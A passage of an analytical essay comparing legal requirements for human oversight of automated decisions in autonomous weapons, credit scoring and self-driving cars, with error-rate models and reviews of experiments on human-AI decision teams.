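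The American argument is somewhat persuasive for states that joined the 1977 protocol, because Article 51 already prohibits them from attacking with weapons whose effects they cannot limit as the protocol requires. But neither the United States nor Israel is a party to it.

### Directive 3000.09

The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, first issued in 2012, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the United States said that no fixed level suits every context, and that judgement about how, when, where and why to use a weapon does not require manual control of it.

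Much of the directive concerns operating limits. A weapon must complete its engagements within a timeframe and geographic area that match what its commander and operators intend. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or ask an operator for further input. The directive also requires realistic testing against adversaries who adapt. If machine learning changes how the system operates, it must be tested again to show that it has kept its safety features.

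Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for urgent military need. Supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from the review if they target objects and not people. The air-defence battery would probably be exempt, so the weapon that leaves people the least time to intervene during use gets less scrutiny from senior officials beforehand. It still has to meet the directive's design and testing requirements.

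### The battery at sea and near an air route

Put the battery on a warship in the open sea. The crew lets it fire automatically at objects approaching within 20 kilometres, and has warned civilian aircraft to stay away. Suppose one stray airliner passes through every ten days and the software mistakes one airliner in 10,000 for a missile. The expected number of airliners it fires at is:

*airliners passing while automatic fire is on × chance of mistaking each one*

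At sea this comes to 0.1 × 1/10,000, or one in 100,000 for each day of automatic fire. A crew member with 7.6 seconds to approve a launch would add little protection and might hesitate when the missile is real. In this case, limits set in advance can replace approval of each launch, and Singapore's objection to a stronger requirement looks sound.

If the same battery is moved to the coast, under a route with 20 airliners an hour, 480 pass in a day and the expected number of wrong launches rises to 0.048 a day, or about one every three weeks. The software has not changed, but the environmental limit that made it safe no longer applies. If the crew allows automatic fire only for ten minutes after a missile warning, about 3.3 airliners pass during that time, and the risk falls to one in 3,000 per activation. This is still more than 30 times the daily risk at sea.

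A limit on speed helps more. Airliners fly at roughly 250 metres a second, so a rule that the battery may fire automatically only at objects faster than 500 metres a second would exclude them, unless the radar measures their speed wrongly. The rule would also exclude many cruise missiles, which fly about as fast as airliners. A cruise missile at 250 metres a second takes 80 seconds to cover 20 kilometres. If detection, launch and interception again need 21 seconds, the crew has 59 seconds to judge the object. The crew can therefore use automatic fire for fast objects and approve launches against slow ones, since slow objects leave time to check what they are.

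When an air-defence system operates near a civilian air route, the best limit may be to close the route. In January 2020, an Iranian air-defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 minutes after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran's investigation found that the unit had misaligned its radar and that an operator had fired without the required approval. Having a person decide whether to fire did not prevent the shootdown. Iran was expecting an American attack but had left its airspace open to airliners, and closing it would have protected the passengers from both mistakes.

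Limits at sea also need supervision. During a 1996 exercise in the Pacific, the automatic gun of the Japanese destroyer *Yūgiri* shot down the American aircraft towing its practice target, after an officer ordered the ship to open fire before the aircraft was out of the gun's engagement zone. Both crew members survived. Somebody therefore has to check that the assumptions behind the limits still hold, and switch off automatic fire when an airliner enters the zone. Norway read Ireland's proposal as requiring roughly this.

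### An approved credit rule

A lender might defend its software in the same way, arguing that its staff exercised their judgement in advance when they tested the scoring rule on 100,000 past applications, fixed the threshold and checked the results for different groups. On this view, having a clerk review individual refusals would only add delay and inconsistency. The argument has some merit, because a written rule is easier to test than a clerk's habits and treats identical files alike.

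But the lender cannot keep its system away from people it could harm. The battery is safe at sea because there are hardly any civilians for it to hit, whereas a loan decision can harm any applicant. The lender could also nearly always wait until the next morning to decide, while the crew has to stop a missile immediately. Automatic refusal saves the lender money, which is a legitimate aim but a weaker reason for automation than the crew's lack of time.

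Approval also means less for a credit model than for a car. Under the AI Act, the model's provider normally carries out the conformity assessment itself, so no outside authority has to examine the decision rule before it goes into use. Approval also would not remove any right the applicant has under Article 22 of the GDPR to request human intervention.

Limits set in advance can still prevent many wrong decisions if they address the kinds of mistake the rule makes. The lender could let the software refuse an application only when every debt it counts matches the applicant's name, birth date and address. A clerk would then have seen the application from the woman whose record included another person's €6,400 of debts. If 60 of the day's 300 refusals contain an incomplete match, one reviewer could examine them properly in six hours, at six minutes each, whereas reviewing all 300 would take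 four reviewers. The other 240 applicants would still be refused automatically, and the limit would not help those whose records match perfectly but are wrong for some other reason.

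## Responsibility, records and the right to contest

Weapons law, data protection and product safety all impose duties after a decision, but they differ in who can start a review and what it can still change. A loan applicant still gets an automatic refusal if her record contains an error that the lender's limits don't catch. If she finds out why, she can complain, and someone may correct the mistake. A civilian whom a weapon misidentifies as a soldier has no chance to complain and have the mistake corrected.

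### Contesting a refusal

Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives people three rights when a company automates a decision under the contract or consent exception. They can obtain review by a person who has the power to change the result, express their view, and contest the decision. For example, a woman whose credit record has been merged with someone else's could say that two of the debts are not hers and ask for a different outcome. These rights would probably be enough in her case, because the reviewer would know which debts to check.

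The article does not require a reviewer who is new to the file, and it does not expressly require reasons for a second refusal, although the regulation's preamble mentions an explanation. An applicant whose challenge fails can complain to the data protection authority or go to court, and can claim compensation under Article 82. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the CJEU held that a breach alone does not give a right to compensation; the person must have suffered damage, though it need not be serious.

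The SCHUFA ruling makes contesting a decision more complicated. If the credit agency's score is the automated decision, the duties in Article 22(3) fall on the agency. Its staff can correct the score but cannot grant the loan, so the applicant may have to get the score corrected first and then challenge the refusal with the lender.

The EU's newer Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225), which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, lets consumers ask the lender for an explanation, give their own view and request a review of both the credit assessment and the decision. These rights arise whenever the assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, so a lender cannot avoid them by having an employee take part in the decision. The directive does not cover mortgages or most loans above €100,000.

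### Explanations, logs and incident reports

Article 86 of the AI Act also applies when a person makes the final decision. Anyone significantly and adversely affected by a decision can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the high-risk uses in Annex III, including credit scoring, but only where other EU law does not already provide it. It will probably have little effect before December 2027, when the rules on those uses begin to apply. An applicant who learns that a credit score decided her case gains no right under Article 86 to have anyone reconsider the decision.

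The explanation depends on what records the lender has kept. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, and providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Banks keep them with the records that financial law requires, often for longer. These logs concern the system more than the overseer. They might show that the model produced a score of 455 at 14:07, but they need not show whether the clerk opened the list of debts. Under the Act, only logs from remote biometric identification systems must identify the people who verified a match. If a lender has to prove that its reviewers did real work, as Uber had to in Amsterdam, it will need records that Article 12 does not require.

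Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must also investigate, and until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. Serious incidents include breaches of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, so a credit model that discriminated against one ethnic group could qualify, though one merged record probably would not.

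For cars, the most useful record shows whether the driver or the system was driving. UN Regulation No. 157 requires a data recorder that logs the time whenever the system switches on or off, signals the driver to take over, or starts a minimum-risk manoeuvre. After a crash, investigators can check whether the driver had ten seconds to take over or no time at all. The Machinery Regulation also requires software-based safety systems to record data on their safety-related decisions and keep it for a year, but only so that manufacturers can prove to an authority that their machinery conforms.

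### Accountability in the weapons report

States disagreed less about responsibility than about control. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that views on control diverged sharply in March. Few delegations disputed the statement in the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025) that "responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines". That draft also required states to ensure individual accountability, including by operating the weapons within "a responsible chain of human command and control". In such a chain, every operator has a superior who gives the orders, supervises and can punish, so an investigator can trace a bad strike up to whoever authorised it.

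A chain of command identifies a responsible officer but does not give that officer control. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that meaningful accountability requires meaningful human control. Even if a commander could not have anticipated what the weapon did, the clause on machines forbids blaming the software, so the commander is the obvious person left to blame.

According to an automatic United Nations transcript, Mozambique said on 2 September that more autonomy should not create a gap in responsibility. Ukraine wanted states to ensure accountability for the *use* of means and methods of warfare, since it is hard to hold a person accountable for the weapon itself. The clause on investigation caused more difficulty. Mozambique supported "internal" mechanisms whose form each state would determine. Peru could also accept dropping the word "internal", and Ukraine argued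 that the duty to suppress and investigate violations is customary law binding on every state, not purely a domestic matter.

The report that states adopted two days later kept measures on responsibility and accountability, as the chair told the preparatory meeting (another United Nations transcript). Before the adoption, Turkey listed paragraphs 41 and 42 among those that use "must" (United Nations transcript). These are probably the former paragraphs 43 and 44, on responsibility and individual accountability, renumbered. Neither the chair nor Turkey mentioned investigations in these statements, and the clause on them may have been removed. Turkey added that it did not accept the "must" paragraphs as settled customary law, the opposite of Ukraine's view of the duty to investigate.

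Existing law partly covers the same issues. The Geneva Conventions require states to search for and prosecute people suspected of grave breaches, such as wilful killing. Under Article 86 of the 1977 protocol, superiors are responsible if they had information that should have alerted them to a subordinate's breach and did not take feasible steps to prevent or punish it. Both rules work badly when nobody intended the harm. If a drone's software mistakes a school bus for a troop carrier after a commander has taken every feasible precaution, there may be no breach to prosecute. The state remains responsible for unlawful acts involving such weapons, according to CCW GGE on LAWS's *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022), but an honest mistake may not be unlawful.

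### Who can start a review

| Law | Record of the decision | Who can start a review | What the person harmed can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | No specific log, but the controller must be able to prove compliance | The applicant | Human review, and compensation for damage |
| AI Act | Automatic logs, kept at least six months | The applicant asks for an explanation, and providers report serious incidents | An explanation |
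| UN Regulation No. 157 | The time of each hand-over | Police, courts and insurers, under national law | Compensation, under national law |
| Weapons law | No general duty to log | Mainly the state that attacked | Compensation through their own state, if the attack was unlawful |

A borrower who is refused a loan is the best person to start a review, because she knows which debts are hers and can give the lender information it lacked. The lender can usually still change the outcome. Civilians under attack may know just as well that they are civilians, but they have nobody to tell and no time to tell them. Weapons law therefore has to rely on people acting beforehand, by verifying the target, setting limits and cancelling the attack if something changes.

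Some civilian decisions, such as certain credit refusals, are also hard to undo, so the contrast is not really between military and civilian decisions. A pedestrian cannot contest a car's decision not to brake, which is why product safety law, like weapons law, places most of its duties before use.

An investigation can partly replace an appeal by finding the cause of a mistake, leading to a correction before the next attack and giving commanders a reason to be careful. But somebody has to start it, and the attacker, who often has the best evidence, is often the least interested in investigating. On 29 August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon at first defended the strike. It admitted the mistake on 17 September, a week after *The New York Times* published evidence that the driver it had targeted was an aid worker. People had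 chosen that target and watched the car for hours. An autonomous weapon could make such a mistake harder to reconstruct, particularly if it destroyed itself along with its data.

Reparation is weaker still. Article 91 of the 1977 protocol makes a state that violates the rules liable to pay compensation, but courts have mostly refused to let individual victims claim under it. Payments tend to come late and without any admission. In 1996, eight years after the USS Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without accepting legal liability. The settlement provided $300,000 for each wage earner killed and $150,000 for each of the other victims.

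Civilian law is more generous to people injured by machines. The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers pay for death, injury and property damage caused by defects, even if they were not negligent. That gives manufacturers a financial reason to prevent accidents. An army that owes nothing for a lawful mistake has no equivalent reason, so investigation and reparation can supplement the safeguards before an attack but cannot replace them.

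### The moral crumple zone

Investigators must decide whom to hold responsible, and the person nearest the machine is the easiest to find. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Elish (2019) argued that this person often takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. She compared the human operator to the front of a car, which crumples to protect the people inside. The operator bears the moral and legal responsibility, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

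Automation moves much of the control to designers and managers, but investigators, courts and newspapers still look for a person at the controls to hold responsible. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators thought it meant the valve was shut. Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice in flying by hand at that altitude, stalled the aircraft. In both accidents, much of the blame went to the operators, who had made mistakes, but under conditions that others had created.

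Two accidents show that this can happen, but not how often. *Drivers Are Blamed More than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (Awad and colleagues, 2020) gives broader support from an experiment. Participants read about crashes in cars that a human and a machine controlled together. They put more blame on whichever had made the only error, but when both had made errors, they blamed the human more than the machine.

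### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 70 kilometres an hour, with one employee, Rafaela Vasquez, behind the wheel to supervise it.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, reported in 2019 that the sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and discarded her earlier movements each time, so it could not predict her path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The software detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before the impact, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay to reduce false alarms, so the car gave no warning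 until 0.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had also disabled the automatic emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car.

Vasquez had looked away from the road for about a third of the trip, and looked up only about a second before the crash. Investigators found that her phone was streaming a television show, though her lawyers disputed that she was watching it. The car travelled about 109 metres in the 5.6 seconds between the sensors detecting Herzberg and the crash. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 metres per second squared would need about 56 metres to stop. Because it was dark, a person might have seen Herzberg later than the sensors did. Still, the board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

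The board named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency, along with Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Some months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It filmed the operators, but managers rarely checked the recordings.

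Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash. Prosecutors announced in March 2019 that they saw no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

The case supports Elish only in part. Vasquez's job was to watch the road, and she could probably have prevented the death by doing so. But Uber decided how the software would treat pedestrians, when it would warn the operator and how many people would be watching. No manager or engineer faced charges, which was a more serious error than blaming Vasquez.

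### Matching responsibility to control

Elish's argument implies that responsibility should match the control a person actually had. A clerk who confirms the merged record with 90 seconds per file and no access to the debts bears little responsibility, and whoever set the workload bears most of it. If she had six minutes and the full records but never opened them, she bears much more. The test has to count control that people gave up as well as control they used. Otherwise an overseer could escape responsibility by looking at a phone, and a commander could do so by never learning how a weapon behaves.

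Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government plans to bring fully into force in 2027, protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for most offences that arise from how an approved car drives itself. A company is responsible for the car's driving instead. The protection ends if the person is told to take over and doesn't do so within the set time.

The objection is that control can be divided among so many people that none of them has enough to be responsible. One engineer wrote the matching rule that merged the two women's records, another tested the model, a manager bought it, and a clerk confirmed the refusal. Each can truthfully say that the others could have stopped the mistake. A company might even divide the work this way to avoid responsibility.

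Compensation and punishment need different tests of responsibility. A lender or agency can owe an applicant money without anyone proving which employee was at fault, because the organisation chose how to divide the work and benefits from it. Criminal punishment should still require a person who could have acted otherwise, and sometimes that will leave nobody to prosecute. Without the threat of prison for managers, deterrence is weaker, because a company can treat a fine as an expense.

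Courts can reduce this harm by asking who had the authority to change the arrangement, as well as who was on duty. An Iranian military court did not do this in the prosecution over Flight 752. In 2023 it convicted ten members of the armed forces and gave the longest sentence to the commander of the missile system that fired. Victims' families rejected the verdict, partly because it did not reach the senior officials responsible for leaving the airspace open.

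## Whether human oversight reduces errors

Blaming an overseer for a machine's mistake makes most sense if a competent overseer would usually have caught it. The laws compared here mostly assume that people can catch such mistakes. But an overseer who can override the machine may also overturn correct outputs, so adding one may increase errors overall.

### A simple error model

Take a system that makes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant a loan, and gets a share *e* of them wrong. An overseer reviews every decision. She corrects a share *d* of the wrong ones and mistakenly overturns a share *f* of the right ones. What remains is the errors she missed plus the errors she introduced:

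*final error rate = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f*

Oversight therefore reduces errors only if *e × d* is greater than *(1 − e) × f*.

Suppose the system errs in 5% of cases, and the overseer corrects 40% of its errors but overturns 3% of its correct decisions. In 1,000 decisions, the system makes 50 errors. The overseer corrects 20 of them but overturns 28.5 of the 950 correct decisions, so the error rate rises from 5% to 5.85%. With the same correction rate, the overseer would reduce errors only by overturning fewer than about 2.1% of correct decisions.

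This overseer is not obviously incompetent, since she is 13 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one. But right decisions outnumber wrong ones by 19 to one, so only 41% of her overrides are correct. Because there are only two possible answers, each override either fixes an error or creates one. Her overrides therefore create more errors than they fix.

The problem gets worse as the system improves:

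| System's error rate | Highest *f* at which oversight helps, if *d* is 40% | Final error rate if *f* stays at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 14.4% |
| 5% | 2.1% | 5.85% |
| 1% | 0.4% | 3.57% |
| 0.1% | 0.04% | 3.06% |

In the last row, the overseer makes a nearly perfect system about 30 times worse, and almost all the remaining errors are hers. In practice, *f* would probably fall too, because people overturn fewer decisions when they trust a system more, but *d* tends to fall for the same reason.

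The same overseer becomes useful if she reviews only doubtful cases. Suppose the software can flag 100 of the 1,000 decisions, and those 100 contain 30 of the 50 errors. She then fixes 12 errors and spoils about two correct decisions, so the overall error rate drops to 4%. Errors are now common enough among the files she sees that she corrects more than she introduces.

### Experiments with people and AI together

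*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. It reports differences in Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

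For oversight, the average matters less than whether people or the AI were better at the task. The combination outperformed both when people were better (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from an earlier study. The AI alone was right 73% of the time in both. Participants spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. Participants classifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Since *e* was 27% in both tasks, the difference comes entirely from *d* and *f*. People who could do the task well themselves were apparently better at telling which outputs to reject.

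Experiments with generative AI have shown the same pattern as the earlier analysis. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents search for, read and pool these experiments. By October 2026 the agents had included 420 papers, hardly any of them in the earlier analysis. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the much smaller set of experiments that also tested AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35).

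In some of the experiments people outperformed the AI, so the finding doesn't quite show that people made the AI worse. Results also varied widely between experiments. Much of this research studies AI helping a person with a task, which is different from a person reviewing a machine's decisions.

Medical trials show the same pattern. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, in which those using conventional resources diagnosed cases with 75% accuracy. Clinicians working with a customised GPT system reached 85% when the system gave its opinion first and 82% when they gave theirs first. The system alone scored 90%, but the trial was too small to rule out chance as the reason it scored higher than the clinicians working with it.

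*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to put numbers into the error model. Forty-six physicians answered dermatology questions, saw an AI assistant's answer with its sources, and could then change their own answers. Over 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 of their wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

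That looks like a clear success, and for the physicians it was. But the counts also imply that the assistant alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. Treating the physicians as its overseers gives these figures:

| | Number of decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant wrong | 92 of 736 | *e* = 12.5% |
| Assistant wrong, physician's final answer right | 31 of 92 | *d* = 34% |
| Assistant right, physician's final answer wrong | 67 of 644 | *f* = 10% |
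| Physician's final answer wrong | 128 of 736 | 17.4% |

With *d* at 34%, oversight would have helped only if *f* had stayed below 4.8%. The physicians answered first and nobody asked them to review a machine's decisions, so the result measures how they took advice. They might have been more reluctant to overturn the assistant if its answer had been the default. The assistant ran on Llama 4 Scout, which was far from the strongest model available, and a better one would have left them less to correct.

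The study also complicates the advice to give overseers sources they can check. Some physicians started with the right answer and then received a wrong one from the assistant. They kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the assistant's citations supported the wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one citation seemed to support it.

Courts may be a more promising setting, because some legal checks consist mostly of finding a fact in a long file. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, studied debt cases that creditors win because the defendant never responds. They audited 188 such judgments in Los Angeles and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment. They then had 66 law students check case files, with or without an AI assistant that quoted the relevant passages. Students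 with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average legal requirement and 25.9% faster. Because the comparison was with unaided students, these gains show that AI can help a reviewer, but not that the reviewer improves on the AI.

People who supervise AI agents have to check a long series of steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight (2026)* describes three user studies in which participants looked for mistakes in an agent's work. A redesigned display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster. It also made them more confident but not meaningfully more accurate, so their confidence was a poor guide to whether the display had improved their accuracy.

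### Arrangements that do better

How people and AI are combined seems to matter at least as much as how good each is. *Beyond AI advice (2026)* compares two arrangements. In the usual one, an AI advises a person, who then decides. In the other, a person and an AI judge each case separately, and another person settles disagreements. The second arrangement gave better results across ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks ranging from medical diagnosis to predicting rearrest.

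The error model suggests why. Suppose two people must independently agree to overturn one of the system's decisions, and each, as in the first example, would correct 40% of its errors and wrongly overturn 3% of its correct decisions. Together they correct 16% of the errors and wrongly overturn 0.09% of the correct decisions. The error rate falls from 5% to about 4.3%, although either reviewer alone would raise it. Real reviewers are never fully independent, so the gain would be smaller.

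Some field evidence also supports having a system hand over only the cases it cannot manage. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions (2026)* reports a randomised experiment on Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao, in which customer-service workers supervised an AI agent. When the agent passed on a problem it could not solve, human intervention preserved service quality. Intervention worked less well when the agent passed on a customer who was already frustrated. For the kinds of chat the agent could handle, customers still gave substantially lower ratings than when people did all the work.

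Average results can also hide good overseers. *Man and machine (2026)*, a review of research on judges and algorithms, describes a study of 62 judges in which some outperformed the algorithm's recommendations, possibly because they were better at picking out relevant information that the algorithm lacked. A court that could identify those judges might let them override the algorithm more freely than their colleagues.

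### Professionals and a discriminatory AI

The AI Act relies on human oversight to protect fundamental rights as well as to improve accuracy. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested whether professionals would stop an AI from discriminating. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* describes the experiment, which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran in 2023 with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

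The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or played a game that tested whether they would repay money. Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times, and earned more if the chosen applicant had performed well. One group decided alone. Another received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third from a "generic" AI that used both, favouring men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers warned the third group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate.

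The professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they had somewhat favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the generic AI. The fair AI did not remove bias by nationality.

Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by following every recommendation. In the model's terms, they failed to correct much of the discrimination and overturned many sound predictions.

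An important limit of the experiment is that the professionals were paid according to how the applicants performed, so they had no financial reason to correct discrimination. That may be realistic, since the professionals interviewed afterwards tended to put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. In the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the centre recommended that organisations stop relying on individual overseers alone and continuously monitor the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions.

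### Green's critique

Green (2021) drew on results like these, which were already common, to argue in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that the law required something people cannot do. Green surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Another 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

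Green finds flaws in all three approaches to human oversight. A rule against solely automated decisions encourages organisations to add a token reviewer. Giving people discretion to override an algorithm often makes decisions worse, as when American judges detained defendants whom algorithms had recommended releasing before trial. Meaningful involvement is supposed to require that people can override the algorithm, understand it and judge independently of it. But people tend to override badly, explanations can increase misplaced trust in the algorithm, and training does not eliminate automation bias.

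Agencies often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions.

Green also argues that oversight rules legitimise systems that agencies should not use. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing as long as the score did not determine the sentence. It upheld one sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that there is no reason to use a score that is not allowed to change any sentence. In Detroit, police arrested a man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although he had said himself that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

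The Detroit case shows that an overseer can greatly reduce errors and still leave most of a system's matches wrong. With *e* at 96%, the overseer from the first example would easily pass the model's test, but the error rate would still be about 58%.

Green proposes institutional oversight instead, in two stages. First, an agency that wants to use an algorithm would have to justify it in writing. Some uses would be banned outright. For the rest, the agency would have to show that the algorithm is trustworthy and suits the decision, and provide experimental evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed. Tests would normally start with members of the public and move on to the officials who would oversee the algorithm. Second, the public or an elected body would review the agency's report, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already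 has a similar rule that city departments may use surveillance technology only if the city council agrees.

Under this proposal, a predictable decision that needs little discretion could be left mostly to a trustworthy algorithm. People alone would make decisions that need a lot of discretion and for which the algorithm is unreliable. In mixed cases, people would decide by default and use the algorithm only if tests showed that it improved their decisions.

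### Replies to Green

One reply is that the studies tested poor oversight. If an overseer needs information, time, competence, authority and a reason to care, an experiment that leaves some of these out cannot show that oversight fails when all are present. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice (2026)* notes that controlled studies mostly use artificial checking tasks. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents (2026)*, a review of AI in hiring, says that a nominal human in the loop is weak evidence. Sterz and colleagues also point to cases in which operators found a system's errors. Green acknowledges one such case, in which staff using a child-welfare screening tool in Pennsylvania overrode many of its mistakes.

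The reply is fair about the Joint Research Centre's experiment, in which the professionals had the power to choose but had little reason to resist the bias and got no feedback. It is harder to say whether most studies fall short in this way, because someone would have to score each experiment against the conditions.

But many workplaces also fail to meet these conditions, sometimes by more than the experiments do. The law students who checked debt cases had more time than the court's own attorneys, who spend about four minutes on a case that must meet over a dozen requirements. A laboratory result may therefore overstate the benefits of oversight as easily as understate them. The reply also becomes untestable if every failure counts as proof that some condition was missing. Anyone who relies on it should state in advance which conditions are enough and then measure *d* and *f* under them,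 which is close to what Green wants agencies to do. Green regards the limits of improved oversight as an open empirical question.

Another reply is that oversight has purposes besides reducing errors. Faas and colleagues give accountability and the preservation of human judgement as ethical reasons for it. A woman refused a loan may reasonably want someone to listen to her, whether or not that reduces the lender's error rate. Her legal rights under Article 22 also don't depend on whether reviewers outperform the model, so a lender cannot refuse her request for human review by citing a meta-analysis of reviewers' performance.

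These are good reasons to have a human reviewer, but only one who actually considers each case. A clerk who confirms refusals by the hundred does not listen to the people affected. As Green warns, she also makes accountability worse if she takes the blame for a system that her managers chose. Human review for the sake of dignity can also lead to more errors. The overseer in the first example adds 8.5 wrong decisions per 1,000, and the people affected by them might have preferred an automated decision.

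Review on request largely avoids this conflict, because people who receive a wrong decision have more reason to complain. Suppose 5% of 1,000 refusals are wrong, and half of the wrongly refused applicants contest the decision but only 5% of the rightly refused do. The reviewer then sees 25 wrong refusals and about 48 right ones. A reviewer who corrects 40% of the errors can now overturn up to 21% of the correct refusals without adding more errors than they remove. Green objects that many people lack the means or knowledge to ask for this kind of review, so it misses errors that a check of every file might catch.

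### Civilian evidence and combat

The same model applies to weapons and loans, but estimates from civilian settings don't apply to combat, which differs in ways that affect every term in the model. Vaccaro and colleagues also warn that such varied results are weak evidence about any particular application.

The error rate is less stable, because an enemy will try to raise it with decoys and jamming. Soldiers train for their task far more than most experimental participants, which should help them, but they also work under fear and time pressure that experiments with law students cannot reproduce. *d* and *f* are also harder to measure, because an army may never find out who was in a building it destroyed, whereas a lender eventually learns whether borrowers repay.

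Errors also differ much more in the harm they cause. The model weights them all equally, so for weapons each side of the inequality has to be multiplied by the harm from that type of error. Suppose an air-defence battery has labelled 100 objects as missiles, and ten are airliners. An operator with the usual rates, who catches 40% of wrong labels and rejects 3% of correct ones, saves four airliners and lets 2.7 missiles through. With 150 people on each airliner and 20 deaths from each missile, the operator saves 600 lives and allows 54 deaths. If each missile would kill 500 people in a crowded city, the operator allows 1,350 deaths. Whether approval should be required can therefore depend on where the missiles would land, even with the same crew and software.

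Evidence from other settings still gives reason to doubt that adding an approval step makes a weapon safer. An army that relies on such a step should test the crew and the software together, in a simulator where the right answers are known, and count both the mistakes the crew caught and the real threats it wrongly rejected. A poor result would be a reason to shift more of the commander's effort to the limits set before launch. The commander would still have a duty to verify targets, even if the software classifies objects better than the crew does.

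## How a common standard could be written

An army that tests its crew and software together, or a lender that plants errors in its reviewers' files, has to decide what score is good enough. None of the laws compared here sets a pass mark for either, so a common standard would have to supply one or explain how to set it.

### The conditions as duties

Each cell in the table lists the duty-holder, the required level and the evidence that would show compliance, in that order. Some levels, such as the reviewer's power to change a result, restate existing law. Others require more than existing law does, especially on time and competence.

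| Condition | Weapons | Data protection | Product safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | State. The crew knows the tested error rates and can foresee the effects of this attack. Test reports and crew exercises. | Lender. The reviewer sees the records behind the score. Sampled files, as the reviewer saw them. | Manufacturer. Users know the machine's limits beforehand and understand its warnings at a glance. Trials with ordinary users. |
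| Time | State. 95% of crews can judge and act before the last moment to abort. Timed exercises. | Lender. Each file gets as long as a proper review takes. Workload records. | Manufacturer. 95% of users respond in time, or the machine makes itself safe. Take-over trials. |
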